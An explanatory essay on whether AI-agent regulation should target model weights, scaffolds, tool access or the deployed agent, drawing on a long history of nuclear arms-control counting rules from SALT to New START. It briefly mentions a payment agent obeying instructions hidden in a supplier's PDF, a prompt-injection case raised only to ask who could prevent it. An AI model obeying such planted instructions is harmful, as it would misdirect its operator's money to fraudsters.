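# Which part of an AI agent should regulation attach to: weights, scaffold, tool access or the deployed agent

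## The parts of an AI agent and the ways a rule can attach to them

An AI agent is a system in which a trained AI model works through a task in steps and acts on other systems, for example by running code, sending email or moving money. Governments that want to regulate agents have to decide whether their rules apply to the model's weights, the software around the model, the tools it can reach, the agent as a business runs it, or the company that builds the agent. A rule about agents in use applies to every firm that runs one, whereas only a handful of developers have to follow a rule about the weights of the most capable models.

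Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. It licenses the underlying model from an AI developer and reaches it over the internet. When a supplier emails an invoice, the software around the model copies the text into the model's input, with standing instructions and a list of permitted actions. The model outputs a request to look up the matching purchase order, and the software runs the lookup and returns the result to the model. If the amounts agree, the model outputs a payment instruction, which the software sends to the bank under the company's login. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for Australia's industry department, treat this loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome as the defining feature of an agent. Many firms they consulted were still cautious in mid-2026 and gave their outward-facing agents narrow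 jobs, such as extracting information from submitted documents. The invoice-paying agent also acts on the information it extracts.

Now suppose the developer licenses the same model to a publisher, which puts it behind a chat window that answers cooking questions. The weights are identical, but a mistake in the chat window can spoil a dinner, while a mistake in the accounts department can send money to a fraudster. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the general point that a model can reason well and have no authority to act, and a weak model can hold broad credentials. Nobody can tell from the weights alone what an agent is able to affect, although a more capable model can do more, good or bad, with the same bank login.

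### What the agent consists of and who controls it

The model is the trained neural network, and its weights are the stored numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run it. In the invoice example, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the company only sends text in and gets text back. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model consists only of trained parameters and the architecture that puts them to work. The paper therefore places outside the model its standing instructions (the "system prompt"), any database it consults while it runs, and the temperature setting, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. An adapter, a small set of extra trained numbers that attaches to a frozen model, falls inside. Filters on inputs and outputs count as part of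 the model only if they contain trained parameters.

The test is fairly clear, but it gives some odd results. The company changes the model if it trains an adapter on five years of old invoices, but only the system if it pastes forty pages of invoice-handling instructions into the system prompt, even if the agent pays the same bills either way.

The scaffold is the software that turns the model's outputs into a sequence of steps. It holds the prompts, the memory, the code that carries out tool calls and any step at which a person must approve an action. Papers use the term differently. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, uses "scaffold" and "harness" as synonyms for everything in the agent that is fixed code or text rather than weights. Reid and colleagues distinguish the harness, which runs the loop and may contain the approval checkpoints, from the scaffold, which adds tools,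 memory and planning modules. The wider sense is usually adequate for regulation, since products such as OpenClaw, an open-source agent, include both.

Zhu and Cai cite SWE-agent, a coding agent whose designers gave the model commands and feedback suited to it, as evidence that changing the scaffold's interface can change results while the weights stay the same. The scaffold also determines what the model sees. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) compares a tester's prose description of a tempting situation with the raw file directory listing that a scaffold supplies. A developer that only asks its model whether it would ever pay a suspicious invoice hasn't tested the agent that pays invoices.

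Tool access means the outside systems an agent can reach, and the credentials and permissions it holds there. For the invoice-paying agent, these are a mailbox, a purchase-order database and a bank account with a payment limit. The company grants the access, and the bank decides what the login can do. It is unsettled whether tools are part of the "system", and Sun and colleagues leave the question open.

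The deployed agent is all of these parts running together for a purpose in a real setting. Zhu and Cai write it as S = (M, H, E, U), for the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the user or institution that delegates authority to it. Tool access belongs partly to H, which handles credentials, and partly to E, which includes the bank itself. They deliberately exclude affected people from U. A supplier whose invoice goes unpaid, for example, never delegated anything to the agent and needs a separate way to complain. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also treats reliability and governance as properties of the model, orchestration and tools together.

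One firm may control all the parts of an agent or only some of them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. OpenAI controlled both the model and the scaffold of its ChatGPT Agent and could observe the deployment. HubSpot, which sells business software, let customers configure agents that ran on OpenAI's models. These agents were joint products. HubSpot could not anticipate every use, and the customer could not inspect the model. The invoice-paying company is in the customer's position, perhaps with a software supplier between it and the model's developer.

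They also found that nearly all 30 agents ran on just three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so a rule about models would apply to few developers. Nine of the 30 let the user choose among models from different providers. The invoice-paying company could therefore swap one model for another over a weekend and keep the same scaffold, the same bank login and most of the risk.

### What the law has defined so far

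Legal and technical texts define AI systems more often than AI models. Sun and colleagues reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and 37 academic studies selected from 896 records. They counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, against 43 for "AI model". The count mixes official and academic texts and includes some definitions twice, so the two-to-one ratio is rough. The content of the definitions is more informative than their number, because many texts define a model only by its relation to a system, or define a subtype such as the "general-purpose AI model" without saying what a model is.

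They trace much of the confusion to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many regulators borrowed. In 2019 the OECD described a model as a representation of the system's environment, an idea it took from a standard AI textbook. By 2024 it was also describing a model as the component that makes inferences, and it used the word in several senses in a single document. This ambiguity is more tolerable in a non-binding text than in the EU AI Act, which puts separate duties on model providers and system providers. Developers' own labels don't settle the distinction either. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro covers safety filters that sit outside the weights.

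A criminal case in Shanghai depended on this boundary. Two developers had built AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, on another firm's language model, and it produced large amounts of sexually explicit text. They argued that the ability came with the model. The court examined what they had added, including changes to the system prompt and how they configured the safety constraints, and convicted them in September 2025. They appealed. One conviction under Chinese obscenity law decides little about other cases, but the reasoning would easily apply to a company that blamed the weights for a payment its invoice-paying agent made because of the company's own instructions.

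### Unit, trigger and duty-holder

Sun and colleagues say regulation should make clear what it regulates, what triggers the obligations and who is responsible. Debates about AI rules often fail to separate these questions. The unit of regulation is the thing a rule names to define what it covers. The trigger is the property or event that brings a unit under the rule. The duty-holder is the person or body that must then comply.

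A rule can name the model, take effect when the developer releases it, and bind the developer as a company. Both "regulates models" and "regulates companies" describe such a rule accurately, but neither is very informative. Changing what the rule names, when it takes effect or whom it binds changes its effect, as these invented rules for the invoice-paying agent show.

| Rule | Unit | Trigger | Duty-holder |
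|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for fraud-related failures | Model | Release | Developer |
| License only models that passed the test | Model | Signing of the licence | Invoice-paying company |
| Build in a payment log | Scaffold | Sale of the software | Software supplier |
| Get a person's approval for large payments | Tool access | Payment above a set sum | Invoice-paying company |
| Report serious payment errors | Deployed agent | The error | Invoice-paying company |

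The top two rows have the same unit but bind different firms. The unit and the duty-holder are easiest to confuse when a rule names the developer itself, because the developer is then both. Such a rule still needs a trigger, for example a level of research spending.

Existing guidance can be sorted the same way. Singapore launched a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026, and Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* describes it as applying to every organisation that deploys agents there, whether the organisation builds them or uses a third party's. Its unit is the deployed agent and its addressee is the deployer, so it would cover the invoice-paying company even if a supplier built the agent.

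Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, distinguish seven kinds of actor that could hold a duty: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, application deployers, enabling platforms and end users. They argue that rules get blunter the further upstream they apply. A chip maker cannot tell an accounts department from a cooking site, so a duty placed there restricts both or neither. Deployers know how the agent is being used, but there are very many of them to check on, and many lack the staff or incentive to comply well. As a tie-breaker, they suggest putting the duty on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a badly set payment limit, that is surely the invoice-paying company. It is much less obvious for a model that follows instructions hidden in a supplier's PDF, since the developer could train the model to resist them, the software supplier could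 screen the file and the company could insist on human approval.

### How a rule can miss its target

A rule is over-inclusive when it covers things that lack the danger it is meant to limit, and under-inclusive when it misses things that have it. A rule can be both at once. Suppose a legislature worries about agents that send money to the wrong people, and writes a rule for all models above some level of capability. The rule burdens the cooking site, which can't pay anybody, but misses an invoice-paying agent that has a bank login and runs on a cheaper model just below the threshold. The event that triggers a rule can also leave gaps. If the rule applies only on release to the market, it doesn't cover a developer that runs the same agent in its own accounts department. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a similar problem in rules for suppliers of training data, where a narrow definition misses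 web scrapers and a broad one burdens Wikipedia and individual bloggers.

Some mismatch is unavoidable, because regulators can rarely measure danger directly before the harm occurs. Instead they use a proxy, a measurable property that stands in for the danger. The best-known proxy in AI is training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which stands in for what the model can do. Curl and Rozenshtein note that controls based on compute will miss dangerous abilities if developers learn to produce them with modest computing resources. A payment limit is also a proxy. It is easy to check in the bank's records and tracks the possible loss reasonably well, until someone sets the agent to split one large payment into twenty small ones. A proxy may fit well when the rule is written and worse later, partly because technology changes and partly because the rule gives people a reason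 to find ways to meet the limit without reducing the danger.

Nuclear arms negotiators had to choose between limiting the dangerous part of a weapon and limiting the visible part, as a regulator does with the invoice-paying agent. A nuclear missile force consists of warheads, which explode; delivery vehicles, the missiles that carry them (bombers count as delivery vehicles too); and launchers, the silos, submarine tubes or vehicles that fire the missiles. The warhead does the damage, but it is small and easy to hide, and for much of the Cold War neither superpower would let the other's inspectors near one. Launchers were easier to count, since satellites can photograph missile silos. Both sides then had years, and strong motives, to look for weapons that the count would miss. AI rules are too new to have a history like that, and the comparison is imperfect because software, unlike a silo,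 can be copied.

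## Why the SALT agreements counted launchers

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range nuclear missiles in May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). Their five-year Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers on each side but did not limit warheads.

The SALT agreements limited launchers partly because of what the two sides could and couldn't monitor, as Lowenthal (1982) concluded in *The START Proposal*, an analysis for the US Congress. In the *Interim Agreement* (National Academies, 1972), both sides undertake to verify compliance by "national technical means", a diplomatic phrase for satellites, radars and other equipment that works from outside the other country, and promise not to interfere with this equipment or hide things from it. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines in shipyards, but not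 the warheads on a missile already in its silo. Counting warheads would have required on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union rejected as too intrusive, as Kieninger (2016) reports in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history of the talks based on American archives.

### What the freeze covered

Neither side could start building fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, though each could finish those under construction. The agreement does not state the resulting ceilings. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* puts them at 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, while Kieninger puts the Soviet ceiling at 1,607.

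A protocol set numerical limits for submarines. The United States had 656 launch tubes and could go up to 710, on no more than 44 modern submarines. The Soviet Union started from 740 and could go up to 950, on no more than 62. Each side had to retire an older launcher for every tube above its starting figure.

The two delegations also agreed not to enlarge silos by more than 10 to 15 percent, since a bigger silo can hold a bigger missile. A 1973 NATO document describes this as the only important limit on the quality of the missiles or launchers. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. It also left out bombers, although the United States had far more of them (574 heavy bombers to the Soviet Union's 156 in late 1978).

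### More warheads on the same launchers

That last omission mattered most, because the United States was already fitting its missiles with MIRVs. A MIRV (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle) is a set of warheads that one missile releases towards separate targets. The United States first tested one in August 1968. The Soviet Union began testing MIRVs in 1973 and deploying them in 1974.

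The agreement allowed both sides to modernise and replace their missiles. The United States could replace a single-warhead missile in a silo with a three-warhead Minuteman III without changing its number of launchers. The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reproduces the two governments' declarations of their forces in June 1979. The United States still had 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 submarine tubes, but 550 of those launchers and 496 of those tubes were now for missiles with MIRVs. In the Soviet Union, 608 of 1,398 land-based launchers and 144 of 950 submarine tubes were for missiles with MIRVs.

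The Defense Department estimated that the United States had 5,700 strategic warheads in mid-1972 and 9,200 at the start of 1979, while the Soviet total rose from 2,500 to 5,000, according to a compilation from the Federation of American Scientists. These figures are probably low, and the compilation's own estimates are higher for both countries. The figures also miss the start of the American conversion, which was already under way by 1972. In Historical Statistics of the United States, warheads on American land- and submarine-based missiles rise from about 2,700 in 1969 to 5,000 in 1972 and 7,900 in 1979. The number of launchers stayed at 1,710 throughout, so the average number of warheads per launcher rose from fewer than two to more than four.

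### Whether American officials saw it coming

American officials knew that the number of warheads on each missile could grow. In mid-1969 Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and later of the SALT delegation, warned President Nixon's National Security Council that leaving some weapons out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that year that the Soviet Union could have eight warheads on each of its largest missiles by 1978. While the US Navy was still refitting its first two submarines for missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads (MIRVs), Time magazine's *Busload of Megatons* reported that the United States could have more than 8,000 missile warheads by the mid-1970s, which turned out to be slightly high.

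Smith proposed that both sides stop where they were, which would have meant ending MIRV tests. American radars and satellites could detect a MIRV flight test, so the United States could have verified a ban on these tests even though it couldn't count warheads in silos. Kissinger's scientific advisers and an outside committee under John McCloy both judged that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without inspectors, though the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed. The limits of satellites explain why the negotiators didn't count warheads, but not why the agreement didn't restrict MIRVs.

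Kieninger's explanation is that Nixon and Henry Kissinger, then his national security adviser, saw MIRVs as a way to regain American superiority. Nixon forbade Smith to propose the freeze to the Soviets. In April 1970, under pressure from Congress, the United States offered a MIRV ban, but with on-site inspections that the White House expected Moscow to refuse. The American offer would have banned testing and deployment but not production, while the Soviet counteroffer would have banned production and deployment but not testing. Each suited the side that made it, since the Americans were close to finishing their tests and the Soviets had not begun. McCloy wrote to Nixon that June that the American position "almost insures a new round of arms competition". The American tests were complete by the end of the summer, so a test ban would have stopped only the Soviet programme.

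Kissinger was fairly open about the bargain after the two sides signed it. In June 1972 he told senators that the agreement confined the competition to technology, where the United States had a significant advantage. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which his office wrote for the Moscow summit, had already listed among the likely criticisms that the agreement did nothing about future offensive threats.

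The choice has a reasonable defence. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *SALT 1*, the Soviet Union was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year during the talks, while the United States had not increased its own total since 1967. Arms Control Wonk (2016) quotes Kissinger's memoirs, in which he calls MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". On this view, the United States gave up launchers it wasn't building anyway and kept the MIRVs it was building. Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted Smith's freeze.

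Kissinger also expected the American lead in warheads to last through the agreement, and according to the Defense Department's figures, it did. But he underestimated the speed of the Soviet land-based missile programme, whose missiles were larger than American ones and could carry more. By March 1973 he was telling the new head of the SALT delegation that unlimited Soviet MIRVs would give the United States "an unbelievable strategic problem". From 1974 the Soviet Union added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force.

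### How SALT II counted MIRVs without seeing them

The next treaty, SALT II, still counted launchers but sorted them into classes. President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it in June 1979. Its limits were nested and now covered heavy bombers. The last two columns of the table show totals from each side's declarations on the day of signature.

| What the limit covered | Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
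|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, then 2,250 by the end of 1981 | 2,283 | 2,504 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 | 1,049 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles | 1,200 | 1,046 | 752 |
| Launchers of MIRVed land-based missiles | 820 | 550 | 608 |

The Soviet Union would have had to scrap about 250 launchers or bombers to meet the overall limit, but it could still have added nearly 450 MIRVed launchers, more than 200 of them on land. The treaty's only restraint on MIRVs was that the build-up would eventually have had to stop.

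Applying these sub-limits required a way to decide which launchers held MIRVed missiles. As in 1972, satellites could not see inside a silo, so the negotiators used flight tests, because each side could watch the other's. According to the US government's account of the talks, in the Aerospace Corporation's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (2021), the sides adopted these counting rules specifically for verification.

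The treaty text, the State Department's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1979), builds the rule in steps:

1. If a side has flight-tested a type of missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles (in effect, warheads), every missile of that type counts as MIRVed, even if the side has also tested it with one.
2. If a launcher contains or launches a MIRVed missile, it counts as "developed and tested" for launching such missiles.
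3. Once one launcher has that status, "all launchers of that type shall be considered" to have it too, and all go into the MIRV totals except those for testing and training.

Lowenthal gives the American slogan for this rule as "once MIRVed, all MIRVed". The rule deliberately included some missiles that carried only one warhead. The Soviet Union had tested its three newest land-based missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, both with MIRVs and with a single warhead, and a single-warhead SS-18 counted toward the MIRV total like any other. The Soviet Union lost some flexibility, but the United States no longer had to know what was in each silo. Regulators of AI agents might want a similar trade, since they too can observe a product more easily in testing than everywhere it runs.

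This type rule counts a missile with three warheads the same as one with ten, so the treaty also froze the number of warheads per type. Neither side could test or deploy an existing land-based missile with more reentry vehicles than it had already tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The limit was four for the SS-17, six for the SS-19 and ten for the SS-18. Each side could introduce one new type of land-based missile, with at most ten reentry vehicles. Submarine missiles could have up to fourteen. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven but deployed it with three, and promised to stay at three.

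The drafters also anticipated that a side could test a missile by putting it through the manoeuvres for releasing extra warheads without releasing any, and still learn much of what it needed to know. The treaty therefore counted release manoeuvres whether or not a warhead came off. Together, the cap and the launcher limit implied a very loose maximum for warheads, without anyone having to count them directly. A side that filled all 820 of its permitted MIRVed land-based launchers with ten-warhead missiles would have had 8,200 warheads on them.

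When two missile types looked too similar, the negotiators sometimes banned one. The Soviet SS-16, an intercontinental missile, appeared to share several components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile outside the treaty. The United States feared it could not tell deployments of the two apart, and the Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16.

### Visible differences that changed the count

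Aircraft posed the opposite problem, because some aircraft of a bomber type were not bombers. The Soviet Union had 31 tankers of the Myasishchev type, which the treaty listed as a heavy bomber, and a rule based only on type would have counted all of them. SALT II exempted an aircraft from its type's classification if it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning features that showed it couldn't perform a heavy bomber's mission and that the other side could see by its own technical means. The lack of a bomb bay would plausibly qualify, but different paint would not, because the owner could paint a bomber the same way. The Soviet Union promised to give the 31 tankers such differences within six months of the treaty's entry into force.

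The negotiators did not apply this standard everywhere. To show that a B-52 or another existing heavy bomber carried no long-range cruise missiles, a side needed only some externally visible difference, whether or not it affected what the aircraft could do. They exempted the Tupolev-142, a Soviet anti-submarine aircraft, by name. (The Backfire, a Soviet bomber whose range the two sides disputed, got a separate written statement.)

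Any missile launcher that a side built or substantially converted after the treaty took effect had to show from the outside whether it was for MIRVed missiles. This requirement didn't cover existing silos, which was a problem at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk.

A declassified US intelligence estimate from October 1972, now on The Black Vault, counted 120 operational launchers for the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, at the two fields. In September 1976, the *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* to Kissinger reported 180 launchers there, all of the type that Americans associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and some held SS-11s, but there was no hard evidence on the mix. Soviet negotiators had just accepted that all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers would count as MIRVed, but they wanted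 these two fields treated as a special case because, they said, most of the launchers there held missiles without MIRVs.

The dispute lasted another year. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a meeting in September 1977 records the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, telling Carter that the Americans had "artificially contrived" the issue. He argued that MIRVed launchers had distinctive visible features and that American equipment could identify them. He nevertheless agreed to count all the launchers at both fields against the limit of 820, and linked this concession to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on MIRVs for the heaviest missiles. The treaty names both fields and includes every launcher in them.

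If the Soviet account of the mix was right, more than 90 of the 180 launchers counted as MIRVed even though their missiles weren't. The two fields together took up 22 percent of the 820 places. An SS-11 in one of these silos used one place, the same as a six-warhead SS-19, so the rule removed the ambiguity partly by giving the Soviet Union a reason to replace its SS-11s with the more dangerous missile.

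### What the launcher count achieved and what it cost

The freeze on launchers held. Seven years later, each side was at or below its ceilings, and the number of Soviet land-based launchers had fallen by about 220 as submarine tubes replaced them. At the earlier rate of 200 new land-based missiles a year, the five years of the Interim Agreement would have added another thousand. The United States could also check the count for itself. It neither required nor relied on Soviet figures for verification, even in SALT II, when the two sides exchanged data on their forces.

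SALT II is harder to judge because it never entered into force. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to delay considering the treaty. Both governments said they would observe it anyway. The United States did so until May 1986, when President Reagan accused the Soviet Union of violations and ended the policy.

Counting launchers rewarded both sides for putting more warheads on each missile. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker has to use at least one missile for each silo it destroys, and gains nothing by going first. With ten warheads on a missile, one launch can threaten several silos, each holding a missile with several warheads of its own. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes how new Soviet missiles, all within the SALT I limits, became a real threat to the Minuteman force. According to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability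 That Wasn't* (2008), a typical American estimate from the late 1970s was that the Soviet Union would soon be able to destroy about 90 percent of US land-based missiles by firing as few as 210 of its 1,400. At ten warheads each, 210 missiles carry 2,100, or two for every American silo. Podvig also points out that American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy's value, so the danger was probably smaller than the estimate suggested.

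## How START and New START counted warheads

In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit warheads as well as the missiles and bombers that carry them. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) allowed each side 6,000 warheads. Instead of counting warheads one by one, the two sides counted launchers, as they had under SALT, and multiplied by the number of warheads the treaty assigned to each type. The successor treaty, New START, relied on each side to declare how many warheads its missiles carried, and let inspectors check a few of the missiles.

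### Multiplying launchers by warheads

The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019), a briefing for the US Congress, describes the START I method. For missiles it had four steps:

1. Count the other side's silos, submarine tubes and mobile launchers.
2. Assume that each one contains a missile.
3. Look up the number of warheads that the treaty attributes to that type of missile.
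4. Multiply the launchers of each type by that number, and add up the results.

An American submarine with 24 tubes for the Trident D-5 missile added 192 warheads to the American total, because each D-5 counted as eight. It added 192 even if the navy had put only four warheads on each missile or left some of the tubes empty.

START attributed a number of warheads to each type of missile, usually the most that its owner had tested it with. SALT II had used flight tests only to sort missiles into those with MIRVs and those without.

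A rule based on tests would let a country build a very large new missile, test it with one warhead, and add more in a crisis. START therefore sets a minimum warhead count for new single-warhead missiles, and for new missiles that reuse an existing multiple-warhead design. The minimum is 40 percent of the weight the missile can deliver, divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. A missile that could deliver 2,000 kilograms, with reentry vehicles of 150 kilograms, would count as at least five warheads (800 ÷ 150 = 5.3), even if it had never flown with more than one.

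The limits applied to these calculated numbers:

| What the limit covered | Limit for each side |
|---|---|
| Deployed missiles with their launchers, and heavy bombers | 1,600 |
| Heavy land-based missiles within that total | 154 |
| Attributed warheads | 6,000 |
| Attributed warheads on land-based and submarine missiles | 4,900 |
| Attributed warheads on heavy land-based missiles | 1,540 |
| Attributed warheads on mobile land-based missiles | 1,100 |

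The sub-limit of 1,540 warheads on heavy missiles was aimed at the Soviet SS-18, which carried ten warheads, so it allowed 154 of these missiles. The United States considered the SS-18 especially destabilising, and the treaty halved the number of warheads on such missiles. The treaty also limited the total weight that each side's missiles could deliver to 3,600 tonnes.

Both sides had seven years to comply, with interim ceilings of 9,150 warheads after three years and 7,950 after five. The Bureau of Arms Control's *START I Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2001) shows that at the end of July 2001, four months before the final deadline, the United States was still at 7,013 and Russia was at 5,858.

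### Empty silos and lighter loads

An empty silo counted as a loaded one until its owner destroyed it, either by digging it out to a depth of eight metres or by blowing it up to a depth of six. A new silo counted once the builders had poured the concrete or a year after they began digging, whichever came first. The rule was cautious, but satellites could at least see the crater left by a destroyed silo.

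The United States removed its Peacekeeper missiles from 50 silos by 2005 and its Minuteman IIIs from another 50 by 2008. It didn't destroy the silos, so all 100 still counted toward the American total as though each held a missile with its full attributed load of warheads.

START let a side claim credit for putting fewer warheads on a missile, an option known as downloading. The credit could not exceed 1,250 warheads at any one time. A side had to download every missile of the type at a base, or on all its submarines based on one ocean. Apart from the American Minuteman III and the Soviet SS-N-18, it could download only two types, by no more than four warheads per missile. If it removed more than two warheads per missile, it also had to destroy the platform that held them and fit a new one, which made it slower to put the warheads back.

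The Arms Control Association points out that the United States removed far more warheads than START's counting rules recognised, so START's total came to exceed the number actually deployed. *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a State Department fact sheet, lists 5,576 American warheads on 1 January 2009. That is more than two and a half times the government's own count of operationally deployed warheads that May, which was 2,126 according to Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in *State Department Confirms FAS Warhead Estimate* (2009).

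By contrast, START undercounted the weapons that bombers could carry. A bomber without long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as one warhead, though it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. An American bomber with long-range cruise missiles counted as ten warheads but could carry up to 20 of the missiles, and a Soviet one counted as eight but could carry up to 16. These rules applied to the first 150 American and 180 Soviet cruise-missile bombers. Each additional bomber counted as the number of cruise missiles it was equipped to carry. Fully loaded, the 150 American bombers could carry 3,000 cruise missiles but counted as 1,500 warheads, and the 180 Soviet bombers could carry 2,880 but counted as 1,440.

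The discount for bombers was deliberate, because bombers take hours to reach their targets and their commanders can call them back, which makes them poorly suited to a surprise attack. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) quotes the arms control expert Steven Pifer, who describes favourable treatment for bombers as a feature of American policy for some 40 years.

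### A limit without a definition

Presidents Bush and Putin signed the next treaty, the Moscow Treaty, in May 2002. It required each country to cut its strategic nuclear weapons to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012. Russia had wanted definitions, counting rules and elimination rules like START's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*. The treaty had none of them, and each side decided for itself what counted as a deployed strategic warhead.

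The two definitions differed most on bombers. The United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases along with the warheads on its missiles. Russia counted no bomber weapons, because none were on the aircraft. Storing 300 cruise missiles at a bomber base would have added 300 to the total under the American definition and nothing under the Russian one.

The Bush administration did not see this as a defect. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, told senators in July 2002 that the United States was making its cuts anyway and Russia could do as it thought best: "You can MIRV your missiles, you can keep more, you can go lower." Each side had to report its total only once, on 31 December 2012, but New START replaced the treaty in February 2011. Until December 2009 the two governments could rely on START's inspections and data exchanges. For the next fourteen months they had no treaty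 inspections to check the limit, and still no agreement on what it meant.

### Declared loads and random checks

President Obama and Russia's President Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It had three main limits, which both sides had to meet by February 2018:

- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, whether deployed or not

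Each side could choose its own mix of forces within New START's limits. The limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers kept either side from holding a large reserve of empty launchers that it could quickly fill, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026) explains.

New START counted the reentry vehicles on each missile. One Minuteman III could count as one warhead and another in a neighbouring silo as three, and the United States could change the loads later. An empty silo still counted toward the limit of 800 launchers and heavy bombers, but it no longer added warheads to the total. It also became easier to eliminate, because its owner could fill it with gravel, as the US Air Force planned to do with its 100 empty silos, or develop another method.

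Each side declared its total and updated it every six months. Inspectors couldn't check every missile, so the treaty used short-notice inspections to discourage false declarations. It allowed 18 a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts had to hand over a list showing how many warheads each missile there carried before the inspectors chose one missile to look at. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to protect secrets, but inspectors had to be able to count them.

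The order of these steps matters because the hosts had to declare the number of warheads on every missile before they knew which one the inspectors would pick. If a side has hidden extra warheads on a fraction *f* of its missiles and the inspectors choose *n* missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one false entry is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If one missile in ten is overloaded, a year's ten inspections have about a 65 percent chance of finding one. If one in a hundred is overloaded, the chance is just under 10 percent in a year and about 63 percent over ten years. In practice, inspectors spent some of their ten visits on bombers and submarines, and no base held a perfectly representative sample of the force. A few extra warheads could easily have escaped detection but would hardly have changed the military balance, while cheating on a useful scale was much riskier.

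### Why a bomber counted as one warhead

New START's count of bomber weapons was far less accurate. Every nuclear bomber counted as one warhead, although some could carry up to 20. Kristensen calculated in March 2010 what this would do to the forces of the time:

| | Estimated warheads | Under New START's rule | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2,100 | 1,650 | 450 |
| Russia | 2,600 | 1,740 | 860 |

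The 1,310 warheads that the rule left out were more than Britain, China, France, India, Israel and Pakistan had between them. The 36 bombers at Engels, a Russian base, would count as 36 warheads even if its bunkers held hundreds. Neither side had to give up bomber weapons to meet the new limit, and each could use the room this left under the limit to put more warheads on missiles. A Russian force exactly at the limit of 1,550, with 860 uncounted bomber weapons, would have had 2,410 warheads, more than the 2,200 that the Moscow Treaty allowed, at least on the American definition.

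The official reasons were mostly practical. Neither country kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector would have found none on board. The negotiators needed an arbitrary number, and they chose one warhead per bomber. American officials told Kristensen that they had wanted to count the actual weapons, but Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bomber bases.

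The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation defended the compromise of counting one warhead per bomber. It argued that if only weapons on an aircraft are deployed, even one per bomber is too many. But weapons in a bunker on a bomber base are there to supply the bombers, and empty bomb bays do not explain why the number had to be one. Kristensen asked at the time why it was not ten, as in START, or twelve, roughly the middle of what these aircraft could carry. The Center also thought that any advantage went to the United States, which had more bombers. But by Kristensen's figures, Russia had nearly twice as many uncounted weapons, which suggests the opposite. The United States had already moved many of its own to central storage.

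FAS's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* reported in 2011 that Russia's first declaration was for 1,537 warheads. This put Russia below the limit seven years before the deadline. The total included 76 bombers, each counted as one warhead, but with up to 16 weapons on each aircraft, they could have carried up to 1,216.

### What each method rewarded and what access it needed

The three treaties could give very different totals for the same weapons. For example, a small American force might have one submarine with 24 Trident D-5s carrying four warheads each, 20 cruise-missile bombers with 300 weapons in a bunker at their base, and ten empty Minuteman III silos, each of which counted as three warheads under START.

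| Method | Submarine | Bombers | Empty silos | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual warheads | 96 | 300 | 0 | 396 |
| START | 192 | 200 | 30 | 422 |
| Moscow Treaty, American definition | 96 | 300 | 0 | 396 |
| Moscow Treaty, Russian definition | 96 | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| New START | 96 | 20 | 0 | 116 |

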